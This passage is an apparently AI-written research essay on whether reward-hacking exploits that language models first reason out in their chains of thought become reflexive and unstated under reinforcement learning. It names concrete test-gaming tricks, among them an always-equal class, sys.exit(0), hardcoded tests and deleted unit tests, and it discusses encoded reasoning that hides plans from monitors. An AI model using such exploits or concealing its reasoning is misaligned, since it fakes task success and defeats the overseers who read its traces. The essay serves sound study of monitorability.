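# Whether exploits first reasoned out in chains of thought become reflexive later in reinforcement learning

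## The hypothesis and the terms needed to test it

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system earns its reward without doing the task its designers intended. It arises in reinforcement learning, one of the methods developers use to train large language models. The model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the attempt, and training changes the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the check has a gap, training reinforces attempts that exploit it as much as honest ones. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, and researchers have found hacks by reading it. It is unclear how long this will keep working, because a model may need the written reasoning only while the hack is new.

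Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) give an example of such reasoning in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained open-weight language models on competition programming problems and set the reward to the share of tests that a program passed. In one example, the task was to sort a list, and at training step 20 the model planned to call Python's sorting function. The tests checked whether the program's result equalled the expected one, and Python lets a class define how its objects are compared. By step 40 the model had defined a class whose objects always compare as equal and returned one of them, which passed the tests without sorting the list. Its reasoning described the class and treated it as a correct solution. At step 140 the model used the same trick, but now wrote that this did not solve the problem and added, "The tests will still accept it, so I'll submit."

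The reasoning grew more explicit between those steps, so the example does not support the idea that a model stops explaining a hack in its reasoning with practice. The example also comes from before hacking was common, since hacks reached a quarter of all attempts in the run only around step 164. If training continued until the always-equal object had earned reward thousands of times, the model might still write out why the tests will accept it, or it might return the object immediately, with only a few remarks about sorting.

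### Traces, rewards and training steps

The trace is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action (most papers call it the chain of thought). A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Each token takes one forward pass, which is a single run of the computation that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token. Each pass goes through a fixed number of layers, but a trace gets around this limit because the model can write down an intermediate result and use it in later passes. "Without a trace" therefore means that the model must do whatever the exploit requires inside the passes that write the answer.

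Writing a program still takes a fair number of passes, and comments in the code can hold reasoning too. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by METR, which evaluates AI models, reproduces a program by OpenAI's o3 that opens with a comment describing how it fetches the scorer's precomputed answer and returns it. That comment is part of the program, so deleting o3's reasoning trace would not have removed it.

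An exploit is a way to earn reward without doing the intended task, and some exploits take much more work than others. A training prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a paper on models that learn to hack, describes two. A program can call `sys.exit(0)`, which ends it with the code for success before the tests have compared anything, or it can check whether its input is one of the test cases. The exit call is the same line for every problem. Hardcoding the test cases requires looking at each problem separately, and o3's search for the scorer's answer takes more work than that. An exploit that never varies is the most likely to become a reflex, so a result about `sys.exit(0)` may not apply to the others.

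An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or the test result, not on the text of the trace. Golechha, Black and Bloom use a reward close to this in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. An attempt scores 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they do not, and it earns a smaller reward for putting the reasoning between the right tags, regardless of what the reasoning contains.

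In one training step, the model makes many attempts, the check scores them, and the procedure adjusts the model's internal weights once. A checkpoint is a copy of the model that researchers save at a given step so that they can compare the model at different stages of training. If a step consists of 256 attempts (a number picked for illustration) and 65% of them use the exploit, about where hacking levelled off in the run of Beigi and colleagues, each step rewards about 166 exploits, and twenty steps reward more than three thousand. Saturation is the point at which the exploit rate stops rising. *SimHack* (2026) also defines an onset, the first step at which at least half of the sampled attempts hack. Most of what the hypothesis predicts would happen after onset, and much of it perhaps after saturation, when the exploit rate alone would no longer show a change.

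### Three claims

The compression hypothesis is the claim that reinforcement turns an exploit that needed written reasoning into a reflexive one that the trace no longer mentions. It has three parts:

1. The model first finds the exploit by written reasoning. Early on, it works the trick out in the trace, and without the trace it would seldom hit on it.
2. Reinforcement makes the action available without the trace. After enough rewarded repetitions, the model carries out the exploit about as often when it writes no trace. This is what "reflexive" means here.
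3. The trace then stops mentioning the exploit.

The claim that a model discovered an exploit by reasoning is hard to establish, because the model may have met the exit trick in the text it learned from before reinforcement learning and may try it without deliberating. Some experiments also tell the model about the exploit. For example, the prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* names the exploits, so the model has nothing to discover, and any reasoning in its trace is about whether to use a known trick. Such experiments can help test whether exploits become reflexive or go unmentioned in the trace, but they provide little evidence about whether the exploits began as reasoning.

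Reasoning about an exploit may still appear in the chain of thought after the exploit has become reflexive. The model can do without this text, but that alone doesn't make the text disappear, and whether an outcome reward would do so is a separate question. The model may also still compute something about the tests, but whatever it computes no longer passes through the chain of thought.

### Verbalization rate and trace dependence

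Testing these claims involves two quantities that are easy to confuse. The verbalization rate is the share of exploiting episodes whose trace states the exploit. Anyone with the transcripts can estimate it by reading them, and developers often leave the reading to a monitor, a second model that flags misbehaviour in traces. Trace dependence is how far the exploit rate falls when an experimenter removes, truncates or replaces the trace, so measuring it requires intervening on a running model.

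Suppose a checkpoint exploits the tests in 60 of 100 attempts and states the exploit in 45 of those 60 traces, a verbalization rate of 75%. When the experimenter makes it answer the same problems with no trace, it exploits the tests 57 times, so its trace dependence is three percentage points. A reader of the transcripts would wrongly conclude that the model reasons its way to the exploit.

For the compression hypothesis, a trace should count as stating the exploit if a reader can learn from it how the program will get its reward. This looser criterion is better than requiring the model to admit that it is cheating. In the sorting example, the model described the always-equal class at both step 40 and step 140, but admitted that the class solved nothing only at step 140. A monitor that looks for admitted cheating would miss the earlier trace.

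On the side of trace dependence, the choice is what to do to the trace. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, define three scores, all of which compare the probability of the model's original answer before and after a change. "Necessity" comes from telling the model to do no thinking. "Substantivity" comes from putting in a trace of the same length from an unrelated task, which matters because extra tokens give the model extra forward passes even if the words are useless. "Paraphrasability" comes from rewording the trace. The formula for necessity is

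$$\text{Nec} = \frac{\log p_{\text{with}} - \log p_{\text{without}}}{-(\log p_{\text{with}} + \log p_{\text{without}})}$$

and it gives 0 if the answer is equally likely without the trace, and approaches 1 as the answer becomes impossible without it. A fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.1 gives about 0.91. The score is touchy near certainty, though: a fall from 0.99 to 0.95 already gives 0.67. For a saturated exploit, which the model may choose almost every time with or without a trace, the plain difference between exploit rates is the safer number.

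*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) cuts the trace at successive points, forces an answer at each, and records the reward it would receive. If an answer forced after the first tenth of a trace receives as much reward as one given after the whole trace, the other nine tenths contributed little to the reward.

Crossing the two quantities gives four kinds of exploit:

| | Exploit rate falls without the trace | Exploit rate holds without the trace |
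|---|---|---|
| Trace states the exploit | The model works out that the tests only compare for equality, then builds the always-equal object. Cut off before that passage, it writes an ordinary sorting program. | The model writes that `sys.exit(0)` will end the run before the tests compare anything. Told to answer at once, it writes the same line. |
| Trace does not state the exploit | Punctuation or odd word choices carry the plan in a private code. Rewording the trace breaks the exploit. | The prompt gives away the answer as a "problem ID". The model writes a derivation and ends with the ID, and it gives the ID just as readily with no derivation. |

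The problem-ID case comes from a loophole that Wang and colleagues planted in mathematics problems. The private code is what Liu and colleagues call encoded reasoning, which they produced on purpose by training a model on traces rewritten with a fixed codebook. A trace could also fit that cell without a code if it copied out the test inputs as "examples to keep in mind" and never explained why.

Published terms tend to cover one axis of the table. Wang and colleagues call a hack explicit if the trace reveals it and implicit if the trace looks benign, and *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) uses the same terms. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) covers the other axis by contrasting a trace that is part of the computation with one that rationalizes an answer the model has already reached. "Implicit" hacking therefore includes both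 models that still need the trace but do not spell out the plan and models that no longer need a plan. Compression, if it happens, produces only the second kind.

### Five courses over training

A single checkpoint gives one point in the table, but the hypothesis is that a run moves from the upper left cell to the lower right. A run could also follow at least four other paths.

| Course | Verbalization rate | Trace dependence |
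|---|---|---|
| Compression | High when the model discovers the exploit, later near zero | High at discovery, later near zero; falls before the verbalization rate or along with it |
| Silent from the start | Near zero throughout | Low throughout |
| Reasoning stays needed | High throughout | High throughout |
| Vestigial reasoning | Stays high long after the need has gone | High at discovery, later near zero |
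| Text removed by pressure on the trace | Falls once the pressure sets in | Can stay high or fall |

Compression and a silent start both produce a final model that uses the exploit reflexively and does not mention it in its trace. A researcher who examines only that model cannot tell whether it ever reasoned about the exploit. Checkpoints from the steps just after discovery show whether it did, if someone saved them.

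Vestigial reasoning is text that persists from earlier training although the model no longer needs it. It is hard for a monitor to distinguish from reasoning the model still needs, because the two can look identical. Only an intervention on the trace can tell them apart. Whether a run shows vestigial reasoning or compression also depends partly on how long training continues. If leftover text fades very slowly, a run that stops at saturation will show a high verbalization rate and low trace dependence, but the same run continued for ten times as long might show compression.

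Pressure on the trace means any training term that acts on the reasoning text and not just on the outcome. Examples include a penalty for length and a penalty whenever a monitor flags the trace, which METR warned also rewards subtler hacks that the monitor cannot detect. A KL penalty is another example. It penalizes the model for departing from the token probabilities of a fixed reference model, and so discourages sentences that the reference model would be unlikely to produce, perhaps including frank ones about cheating the tests. Under such pressure, the verbalization rate may fall along the same curve that compression predicts. If pressure caused the fall, the trace should keep stating the exploit in a second run without the pressure. If the trace stops stating the exploit while the exploit still depends on the trace, the model has not compressed the reasoning, and the trace must contain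 the information it needs in some other form.

All five require that the exploit rate not fall. Traces that stop mentioning an exploit because the model has stopped using it are not evidence for any of them. Different exploits in the same run may also follow different courses. The exit call could become a reflex, for example, while hardcoding test cases still requires the model to look at each problem.

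### Traces as evidence of motives

People read traces to catch exploits and to learn why a model uses them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can hack without seeking reward. The paper gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests with `pytest.mark.skip`, which makes Python's test tool skip them, and never reasons about reward.

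Compression would make a habit hard to distinguish from reasoning that the model no longer writes down. A model might begin by reasoning about the grader and end with only a habit of skipping tests, having lost the motive recorded in its early traces. Or the reasoning might have moved out of the text and into the forward passes, in which case the motive is intact and would show up again on a new task with a different gap. The late traces could look identical in both cases. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat written reasoning about graders as evidence of reward-seeking but a poor way to measure it. They change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

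The errors can run in either direction. If the reasoning is vestigial, a trace that talks at length about fooling the tests overstates how much the model deliberates now. If the reasoning has been compressed, a monitor flags fewer traces over time while the exploit rate stays the same, and a developer who watches only the flags will conclude that the problem is going away. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports a similar ambiguity. Written reasoning about graders and oversight became rarer in one test, and it could not yet be determined whether the model had come to act well for good reasons or had learned not to write the reasoning down. If exploits do compress, traces from the first steps after discovery reveal the most about motives, and a developer who starts reading at the end of training will miss them.

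## What outcome rewards do to reasoning that is no longer needed

An outcome reward is a single number assigned after the model finishes writing. The attempt may run to thousands of tokens, and the reward contains no information about which of them led to it. The effect on the reasoning behind a well-practised exploit depends on how the training update distributes the reward across those tokens.

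### How one reward reaches every token

Developers mostly train language models with some form of policy gradient, where "policy" means the model seen as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. For one episode, the update moves the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$A \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the token the model wrote at position $t$, $h_t$ is the text before it, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability the model gave that token. $A$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the episode scored than some baseline. A positive $A$ raises the probability of every token in the episode in the context where the model wrote it, and a negative $A$ lowers it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a form of the credit-assignment problem, since one final reward has to supervise many tokens.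 *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) describes a widely used variant in which all tokens in a response share the same advantage, whether or not they affected the result.

When an episode containing an exploit earns reward, the update makes the reasoning trace more likely given the prompt, and the exploit more likely given the prompt and trace together. The model can use both when it writes the exploit. It may copy the plan from the trace, or it may respond directly to signs in the prompt of a gap in the tests. The update strengthens any connection that raises the probability of the exploit's tokens, so a direct link from prompt to exploit can grow while the model is still writing out its reasoning.

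The direct link from prompt to exploit grows more slowly when the trace has already made the exploit likely. The derivative of $\log \pi$ with respect to a token's own logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) is one minus the token's probability. If the trace has just included a plan to call `sys.exit(0)`, the model may give that line a probability of 0.99, and the update is scaled by 0.01. If the trace did not include the plan and the model had a 30% chance of writing the call anyway, the factor is 0.70. The direct link is therefore trained mostly by episodes in which the model exploits the tests without writing the plan first. If the model writes the plan every time, even thousands of rewards do little to strengthen the link. Those rewards do train the forward passes that write the plan to respond to the prompt alone, and some of that training may carry over when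 an experimenter removes the trace.

A single successful episode makes every token in it more likely. Over many episodes, though, the updates to a phrase that is equally common in successes and failures cancel out, except for noise. Phrases become more likely overall when they correlate with reward, even if they didn't cause it.

### Two routes to the same reward

A small model shows when these pushes favour reasoning. Suppose a language model has found an exploit, and in each episode it either reasons explicitly, with probability $p$, or acts directly. Explicit reasoning earns an average reward of $r_e$, and direct action earns $r_i$. Writing the trace costs $c$, for whatever reason. The expected reward is

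$$J = p\,(r_e - c) + (1-p)\,r_i$$

Training adjusts the logit of $p$, and a small change in that logit changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. The gradient on the logit is therefore

$$p(1-p)\,(r_e - c - r_i)$$

At $p = 0.5$ the first factor is 0.25, which gives:

| $r_e$ | $c$ | $r_i$ | $r_e - c - r_i$ | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | +0.075 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.93 | −0.03 | −0.0075 |
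| 0.95 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.02 | +0.005 |

When direct action works only 60% of the time, training strongly favours reasoning, and a penalty of 0.05 on the trace hardly matters. Once direct action works 93% of the time, the trace adds only 0.02 in reliability, which is less than the penalty, so training favours direct action instead. Without the penalty, training still favours reasoning, but the push is a fifteenth of its original strength. If direct action becomes as reliable as reasoning ($r_i = r_e$) and there is no penalty, the gradient is zero at every value of $p$, so the model keeps whatever mixture of reasoning and direct action it had at that point.

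So outcome reward alone gives the model little reason to drop its reasoning, but a small penalty on reasoning is enough to give it one. The exception is when reasoning earns less reward than acting directly, which is plausible for exploits. A model that spells out that a trick doesn't solve the problem may sometimes go on to write an honest program, and that program may fail the tests. In that case $r_i$ exceeds $r_e$, and the outcome reward itself favours skipping the reasoning.

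Even when reasoning is at a net disadvantage, it disappears slowly. Suppose the disadvantage stays at 0.03 and training follows the gradient at a constant rate. Then $p$ takes nearly twice as long to fall from 0.95 to 0.5 as from 0.5 to 0.1, and the fall from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about seven times as long as the fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The factor $p(1-p)$ is small near both ends. When $p$ is near 1, the model produces few silent episodes to compare against. This is one reason why a run that stops at saturation may still have traces that describe the exploit openly.

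This model is crude. It holds $r_i$ fixed, although the direct route improves with practice, and it leaves out the fact that a real trace can mention an exploit in half a sentence or discuss it for pages.

### Saturation

The advantage $A$ depends on a baseline, and much recent work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes the baseline from the model's other attempts at the same prompt. The model answers the prompt several times, eight for example, and attempt $i$ gets

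$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

If all eight attempts at a prompt earn the same reward, none differs from the group's average, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls these "zero-variance prompts". If a model succeeds half the time, fewer than 1% of its groups of eight will have uniform rewards. That share rises to about two thirds at a success rate of 95% and to more than nine in ten at 99%. Consistent with this, *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) derives that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the group's gradient is largest at a success rate of 50%.

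Learning from the outcome therefore almost stops once an exploit nearly always earns reward. The remaining learning comes from rare failures. If seven of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about 0.38 and the failure gets about −2.65, so the update mainly discourages whatever the failed attempt did. Some developers also use dynamic sampling, which discards groups of attempts that all earn the same reward and samples more prompts until the batch is full. *State2State* (2026), a paper on training agents, uses this method. It keeps the updates large, but they come from prompts where success still varies, so the exploit is reinforced no more than before.

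The argument is weaker if the exploit rate levels off well below 100%. In Beigi and colleagues' run, hacking settled at around 65% of attempts. If many of the other attempts failed, most groups contained both rewarded and unrewarded attempts, and the reward was still affecting the traces.

Where the argument holds, later changes in the reasoning trace should come mainly from penalty terms in the reward or from drift, and repeating the same reward should have little effect by itself.

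Penalties in the reward can have a much larger effect at this stage. Suppose all eight attempts succeed, but four state the exploit in the trace and lose 0.05 for it. The rewards are 0.95 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.025. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if those four attempts had failed outright. When some attempts were still failing, the failures accounted for most of the standard deviation, so a 0.05 penalty had little effect. The amplification depends on dividing by the standard deviation. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a write-up of experiments with small open models, uses a GRPO variant that skips this step, so a small penalty stays small there.

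Drift is change that no reward favours. The model uses the same weights for every task, so updates from tasks it is still learning can alter its traces on a task it has mastered. In the comments on a post called *The unintelligibility is ours*, one participant uses drift to explain why OpenAI's o3 wrote strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", arguing that nothing pushed the model to keep to a humanlike style. Another replies that garbled text is less efficient than English, so ordinary efficiency pressure should remove it. A third reports that the repetitive strings appeared mostly after safety training, and that before it the wording had already shifted in meaning but was less degenerate. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, several training setups, especially those that sampled at high temperature (more randomly), produced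 high accuracy alongside nonsensical tokens, which gives some experimental support to the idea that reward does not penalise strange text.

Drift has no consistent direction, so it could blur the statement of an exploit, garble it or leave it unchanged, whereas a penalty should push the same way in every run.

### The argument for vestigial reasoning

The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* starts from much the same account of the update. Its author had assumed that reinforcement learning would trim a trace until every token was useful, but later concluded that many tokens serve no purpose. The essay compares training to evolution, which keeps whatever accompanied success and can leave useless organs behind.

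The essay describes a race between explicit and implicit reasoning. When a trace states the right consideration, the model usually acts on it and earns reward, so early training reinforces stating it. Meanwhile, the model is also learning to use the consideration within a single forward pass. Once this implicit route works as well, stating the consideration no longer correlates with reward, so training neither adds such statements nor removes existing ones. The mix of traces at convergence is then "ossified forever". This is the two-route model with $c = 0$ and $r_i$ rising to meet $r_e$. According to the essay, the final mix depends on how often the untrained model reasoned explicitly, how quickly that habit spread across tasks, and how hard the task is to do in one pass. Its supporting evidence is a model trained on loan decisions, which mostly made the same decisions when forced to answer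 immediately.

The author also applies this to an exploit. OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks where it could earn reward by deleting the unit tests. Under outcome reward alone, the model wrote short traces in which it openly planned the deletion. The author suggests that the model at first tried to solve the problem and deleted the tests when it got stuck, and that it later sometimes deleted them straight away, which removed the risk of submitting a wrong solution and so correlated even better with reward. The author guesses that the surviving plan is vestigial, since a model that thinks of deleting the tests immediately could probably do so without writing anything, but admits that this is speculation.

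There is decent evidence that, on honest tasks, outcome reward leaves reasoning in place even when it has little effect on the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 puzzle-like tasks. They cut each trace short, as Wang and colleagues did, and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed. This causal importance fell during training on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1, close to no effect, on 18. The model still wrote traces, but they were often vague plans or restatements of the question. The researchers then retrained the model to answer directly. On tasks where the trace had ended up uninformative and with little effect on the answer, the direct version did about as well, roughly five points better on average. On the other tasks, the reasoning version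 led by 18 points. A trace's importance at the end of training also correlated with its importance at the start ($\rho = 0.40$), which fits the claim that the starting model shapes the final mix.

*Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (Singh, Singha and colleagues, 2025) reports results that point the other way. Models were rewarded only for a right or wrong final answer on mathematics, code and commonsense questions, and the paper describes no length term. Traces grew as accuracy improved, peaked, and then shrank, and the trained models kept their accuracy with the reasoning switched off. This is close to what the compression hypothesis predicts. The two-route model can produce it without a penalty on length only if direct answers became more reliable than reasoned ones. But the runs lasted 100 iterations with measurements every 50 steps, which seems to leave very few points on each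 curve. The paper also doesn't state its limit on response length, and a tight limit could have acted as a penalty.

The replies to the vestigial-reasoning essay concentrate on costs too. One commenter doubts that useless reasoning would last if training used a strong length penalty, rewarded only outcomes otherwise, and tested the model on the kind of input it had trained on. On this view the essay's examples are special cases, either because the test inputs were unusual or because a monitor was penalizing the trace, and models such as DeepSeek's R1 ramble because their developers didn't charge for length. The author largely agrees. A length penalty would probably fix vestigial reasoning, and in the loan setting it would probably end with no trace at all. (The author adds that such a penalty is technically process supervision, meaning a reward that depends on the trace itself.)

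The two sides largely agree about the mechanism, but they disagree about which conditions real training runs meet and whether developers should want length penalties. Daniel Kokotajlo opposes the penalties because a model that learns to choose its words carefully may also learn to choose words that avoid suspicion. Lukas Finnveden supports them because a long trace gives a model more room to hide a message. According to the essay, vestigial text has some value as a record of how the model once reasoned, and a length penalty would destroy that record.

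Another commenter asks about tasks that no single forward pass can solve, such as a twenty-line proof. The author expects partial compression, in which the model might handle five steps per pass and still write out all twenty. For an exploit such as hardcoding a problem's expected outputs, the chain of thought could then contain a few necessary notes among unnecessary ones.

A third commenter gives a small example of the direct link. They trained a model to file expense claims, rewarding larger amounts and penalizing traces that openly planned to lie. The model overclaimed with innocent-looking traces, and it still overclaimed when the commenter deleted the trace. The commenter attributed this to a simple circuit that reads the numbers in the prompt when the model gives its answer and inflates them. Because of the penalty on the trace, this isn't pure outcome training, but it shows that a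 simple circuit can be enough for a reflexive exploit.

### What can act as the cost

Length penalties are the most obvious candidate. Writing out reasoning costs computing time, so developers have a commercial reason to shorten it, and *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, lists length penalties among the reasons to expect traces to become less useful to monitors. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compare three ways to apply the pressure, and *Side effects of length penalty in RL* uses a fourth. They don't all supply the same $c$:

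| Method | Reward | When a longer trace costs more |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkPrune | 1 if the answer is correct after a cut at a fixed number of tokens, otherwise 0 | Only past the limit |
| L1 | Correctness, minus a charge for each token above or below a target stated in the prompt | Only above the target; below it, a shorter trace costs more |
| Group length penalty | Correctness, plus a bonus or charge for length relative to the shortest and longest attempts in the group | Always, for correct answers |
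| Penalty in *Side effects* | Correctness × (1 − α·σ(z)), where z is the length in standard deviations from the mean of the group's correct attempts | Always, for correct answers |

Under ThinkPrune, a model that already writes short traces loses no reward by stating an exploit. The two relative penalties always favor shorter attempts, because some attempt is always the longest in its group, even if lengths range only from 20 to 30 tokens. These penalties can also be large. With α = 0.4, one of the settings in *Side effects*, a correct attempt one standard deviation longer than average scores about 0.71, and one a standard deviation shorter scores about 0.89. That gap of 0.18 is about nine times the 0.02 that reasoning added in the worked example.

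Stating an exploit takes perhaps one sentence, so a length penalty should remove failed attempts and repeated checks well before it removes "the tests only compare for equality". The measurements mostly agree. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three small models on mathematics under length penalties and tested whether a monitor could tell from the trace that a user's views had swayed an answer. The monitor did almost as well on traces up to 70% shorter. With a misleading cue in medical questions, detection held up until the tightest length budget and then dropped on all three models. For one of them, the monitor judged that the trace had ignored the cue in 40% of responses, up from 6%. *Side effects* even found that models admitted to using a planted hint more often in shorter traces, and attributed about 59% of the increase to something other than the change in length. Neither study trained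 a model on an exploit, so both measure how a length penalty affects admissions that earlier training had not rewarded.

Length penalties can also change which exploits a model uses. The models in *Side effects* took more shortcuts after training. When counting spelling mistakes in a long text, one model began checking paragraph by paragraph instead of word by word, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 84%. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models under a word-count penalty learned to reason about reward hacks in Chinese, which reduces the penalty without reducing the reasoning.

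Training can favor shorter responses even without a length penalty, because an attempt that hits the maximum response length or times out before submitting an answer gets no reward. The vestigial-reasoning essay uses this to explain why the model in OpenAI's experiment dropped words such as "the" and "is" even though, on the essay's theory, brevity earned no reward. If long attempts sometimes ran out of time, dropping unneeded words would have correlated with reward. This effect is probably small for exploits, since most take less writing than an honest solution.

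Short traces can also correlate with reward by accident. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that some models trained on rewards based on the log-probability of a reference answer cut their traces to about 10 tokens and never recovered. The paper has no complete explanation, but suggests that the starting model, which had not trained with traces, predicted answers better after short ones, and that this early correlation started the decline. The decline didn't occur in the paper's ordinary reinforcement learning runs, so it seems to depend on the type of reward.

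Some terms make $c$ negative and so protect the trace. For example, Golechha and colleagues give a small reward for tagged reasoning, which protects the presence of a trace but not its content.

The KL penalty is harder to classify. It penalises divergence from a reference model, which in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), for instance, is a frozen copy of the model's own starting point. The penalty matters most when every attempt in a group succeeds, because, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, it is then the only term that still produces a gradient. It probably penalises a frank sentence about fooling the tests, but once that sentence is in the trace, the exploit is a natural continuation and adds little to the penalty. If the trace doesn't mention the exploit, the penalty falls on the exploit itself. Whether the penalty favours leaving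 the plan unstated depends on how unlikely the exploit is under the reference model without that sentence. A bare exit call after a page of honest derivation would be heavily penalised, while a lookup table of test values might pass for ordinary code.

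## Models trained to drop their reasoning steps

For an exploit to become a reflex, the reasoning in the model's trace has to move into the forward passes that write the answer. Researchers have deliberately trained models to make this shift since at least 2023, because long traces take a lot of time and computation to generate. In an early example, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) started with a model that wrote out its steps. For 12 × 3, it wrote 6 + 30 and then 36. The researchers trained another network to predict that model's internal activations from the question alone, so that it could answer without writing the steps.

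### Removing steps one at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, used a simpler method and gradually shortened the training examples. For 12 × 34, the full example gives the partial products, 48 + 360, and then the answer, 408. The model writes digits in reverse order, so the partial products take six tokens: 8, 4, +, 0, 6, 3. At stage 0 the model trains on the full example. In later stages it trains on examples with more of these tokens deleted, and by stage 6 it goes straight from the question to 408.

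The gradual schedule matters because written steps show the model how to break the problem up during training and also hold intermediate results when it answers. Removing the steps in stages lets the model learn from them while it takes on only a little more of the calculation internally at each stage. A model trained from the start on bare questions and answers is never shown how to break the problem up.

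### A proof for parity

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, prove that training a model to drop its reasoning steps can work on a task called parity. The input is *n* bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the bits at *k* secret positions. Flipping any one secret bit flips the label, so a guess that includes only some of the secret positions does no better than chance, and partial progress gives training no signal. Earlier work showed that gradient-based training on inputs and labels alone can't learn the task from a reasonable (polynomial) number of samples. If the training examples include intermediate products, even a one-layer transformer can learn it.

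Huang and colleagues arrange the intermediate products as a tree. With *k* = 8, the trace has seven entries: four products of pairs, two products of four bits, and the final product. Their curriculum, Log-ICoT, removes one level of the tree at a time:

| Stage | What the trace still shows |
|---|---|
| 1 | All seven products |
| 2 | The two products of four bits and the final product |
| 3 | The final product only |

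This takes log₂(*k*) stages, compared with *k* − 1 for a schedule that removes one token at a time. The first stage trains the first layer to find the right pairs. When the pair products disappear from the text, the first layer still computes them internally, and the second layer learns to combine them. Each further stage adds a layer.

The theorem covers a transformer with log₂(*k*) layers that gets one training update per stage. If *n* is large and each stage uses a fresh batch of slightly more than *n*² examples, the model almost certainly learns to compute the parity in a single forward pass, with an error that shrinks very fast as *n* grows. Huang and colleagues also trained a four-layer model with *n* = 30 and *k* = 16, which gives about 145 million possible secret sets. Its error jumped at each new stage but quickly fell back to near zero, and the final model got every validation example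 right.

The proof relies on a heavily simplified transformer. A fixed function multiplies two bits, and preset gates assign each layer to one level of the tree. A special attention mask limits which positions each entry can read, and training rounds the weights to whole numbers after every update. Training therefore only has to learn which two positions to multiply at each point.

The curriculum also replaces the deleted products with blanks instead of shortening the text, and the model stores its intermediate results at those blank positions. The model would presumably fail without the blanks. A model could stop depending on the words of its trace while still depending on the positions they occupied.

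### Worse performance on unfamiliar inputs

In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested staged removal on a task with more obvious step-by-step work. The model keeps a running count that wraps around at some number. If the count wraps at 7 and stands at 3, adding 5 gives 1, and then adding 6 gives 0. The full trace lists the count after each of 15, 20 or 25 steps. The researchers ran each configuration with 30 random seeds and counted a run as a success if accuracy was above 95%.

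Models trained only on questions and final answers failed, while models that wrote every step succeeded and did almost as well on shifted inputs, which are sequences with unusually skewed totals. Models trained with staged removal often did very well on ordinary inputs without writing any steps, but far fewer of them succeeded on shifted inputs. In two runs that the paper plots, with counts that wrap at 3 and at 4 over 25 steps, accuracy on shifted inputs fell as training removed more tokens.

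Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that the model has to do the wrap-around arithmetic on many numbers at once, and learns to do this reliably only for the sequences it usually sees. A rough calculation makes this plausible. If the count wraps at 3 and each of 25 inputs is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, the total before wrapping averages 25 with a standard deviation of about 4, so training rarely includes totals below 13 or above 37. A model that adds everything before wrapping therefore gets little practice outside that range, while one that writes each step never has to add anything larger than 2 + 2.

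Other results suggest that internalized models find a shortcut instead of running through the same steps silently. Some one-layer models learned to give the final count directly. For a fixed number of parameters, making the model wider helped more than adding layers, and 25-layer models did poorly. Counts that wrap at 11 or 13 were harder to internalize than counts that wrap at 14, 15 or 16. All of them were easy for models that wrote the steps, so how easily a model does a task with written steps is a poor guide to how easily it will learn to do without them. Tsilivis and colleagues conjecture that numbers with small factors are easier because the model can keep separate smaller counts, such as one that wraps at 3 and one that wraps at 5 instead of one that wraps at 15. This doesn't explain the result for 16, which can't be split this way.

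They also prove their own parity result for a one-layer model that drops its steps one at a time. That model is correct on every input, so internalization need not make a model worse on unfamiliar inputs. They attribute the difference between this model and their trained models mainly to arithmetic, which the proof fixes but the trained models had to learn.

Tsilivis and colleagues avoided some of the damage by training a model on a mixture of examples that included anywhere from none to all of the reasoning steps, along with a hint about how long the answer should be. The model could answer directly or write out every step, and when it wrote out every step, it did better on shifted inputs than the models from staged removal. Reinforcement learning may resemble this mixture more closely than staged removal, since a model's own attempts at a problem vary in how much they write. If so, a model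 that had learned to use an exploit directly could still reason about it on a new task.

### Reasoning that shrank during reinforcement learning

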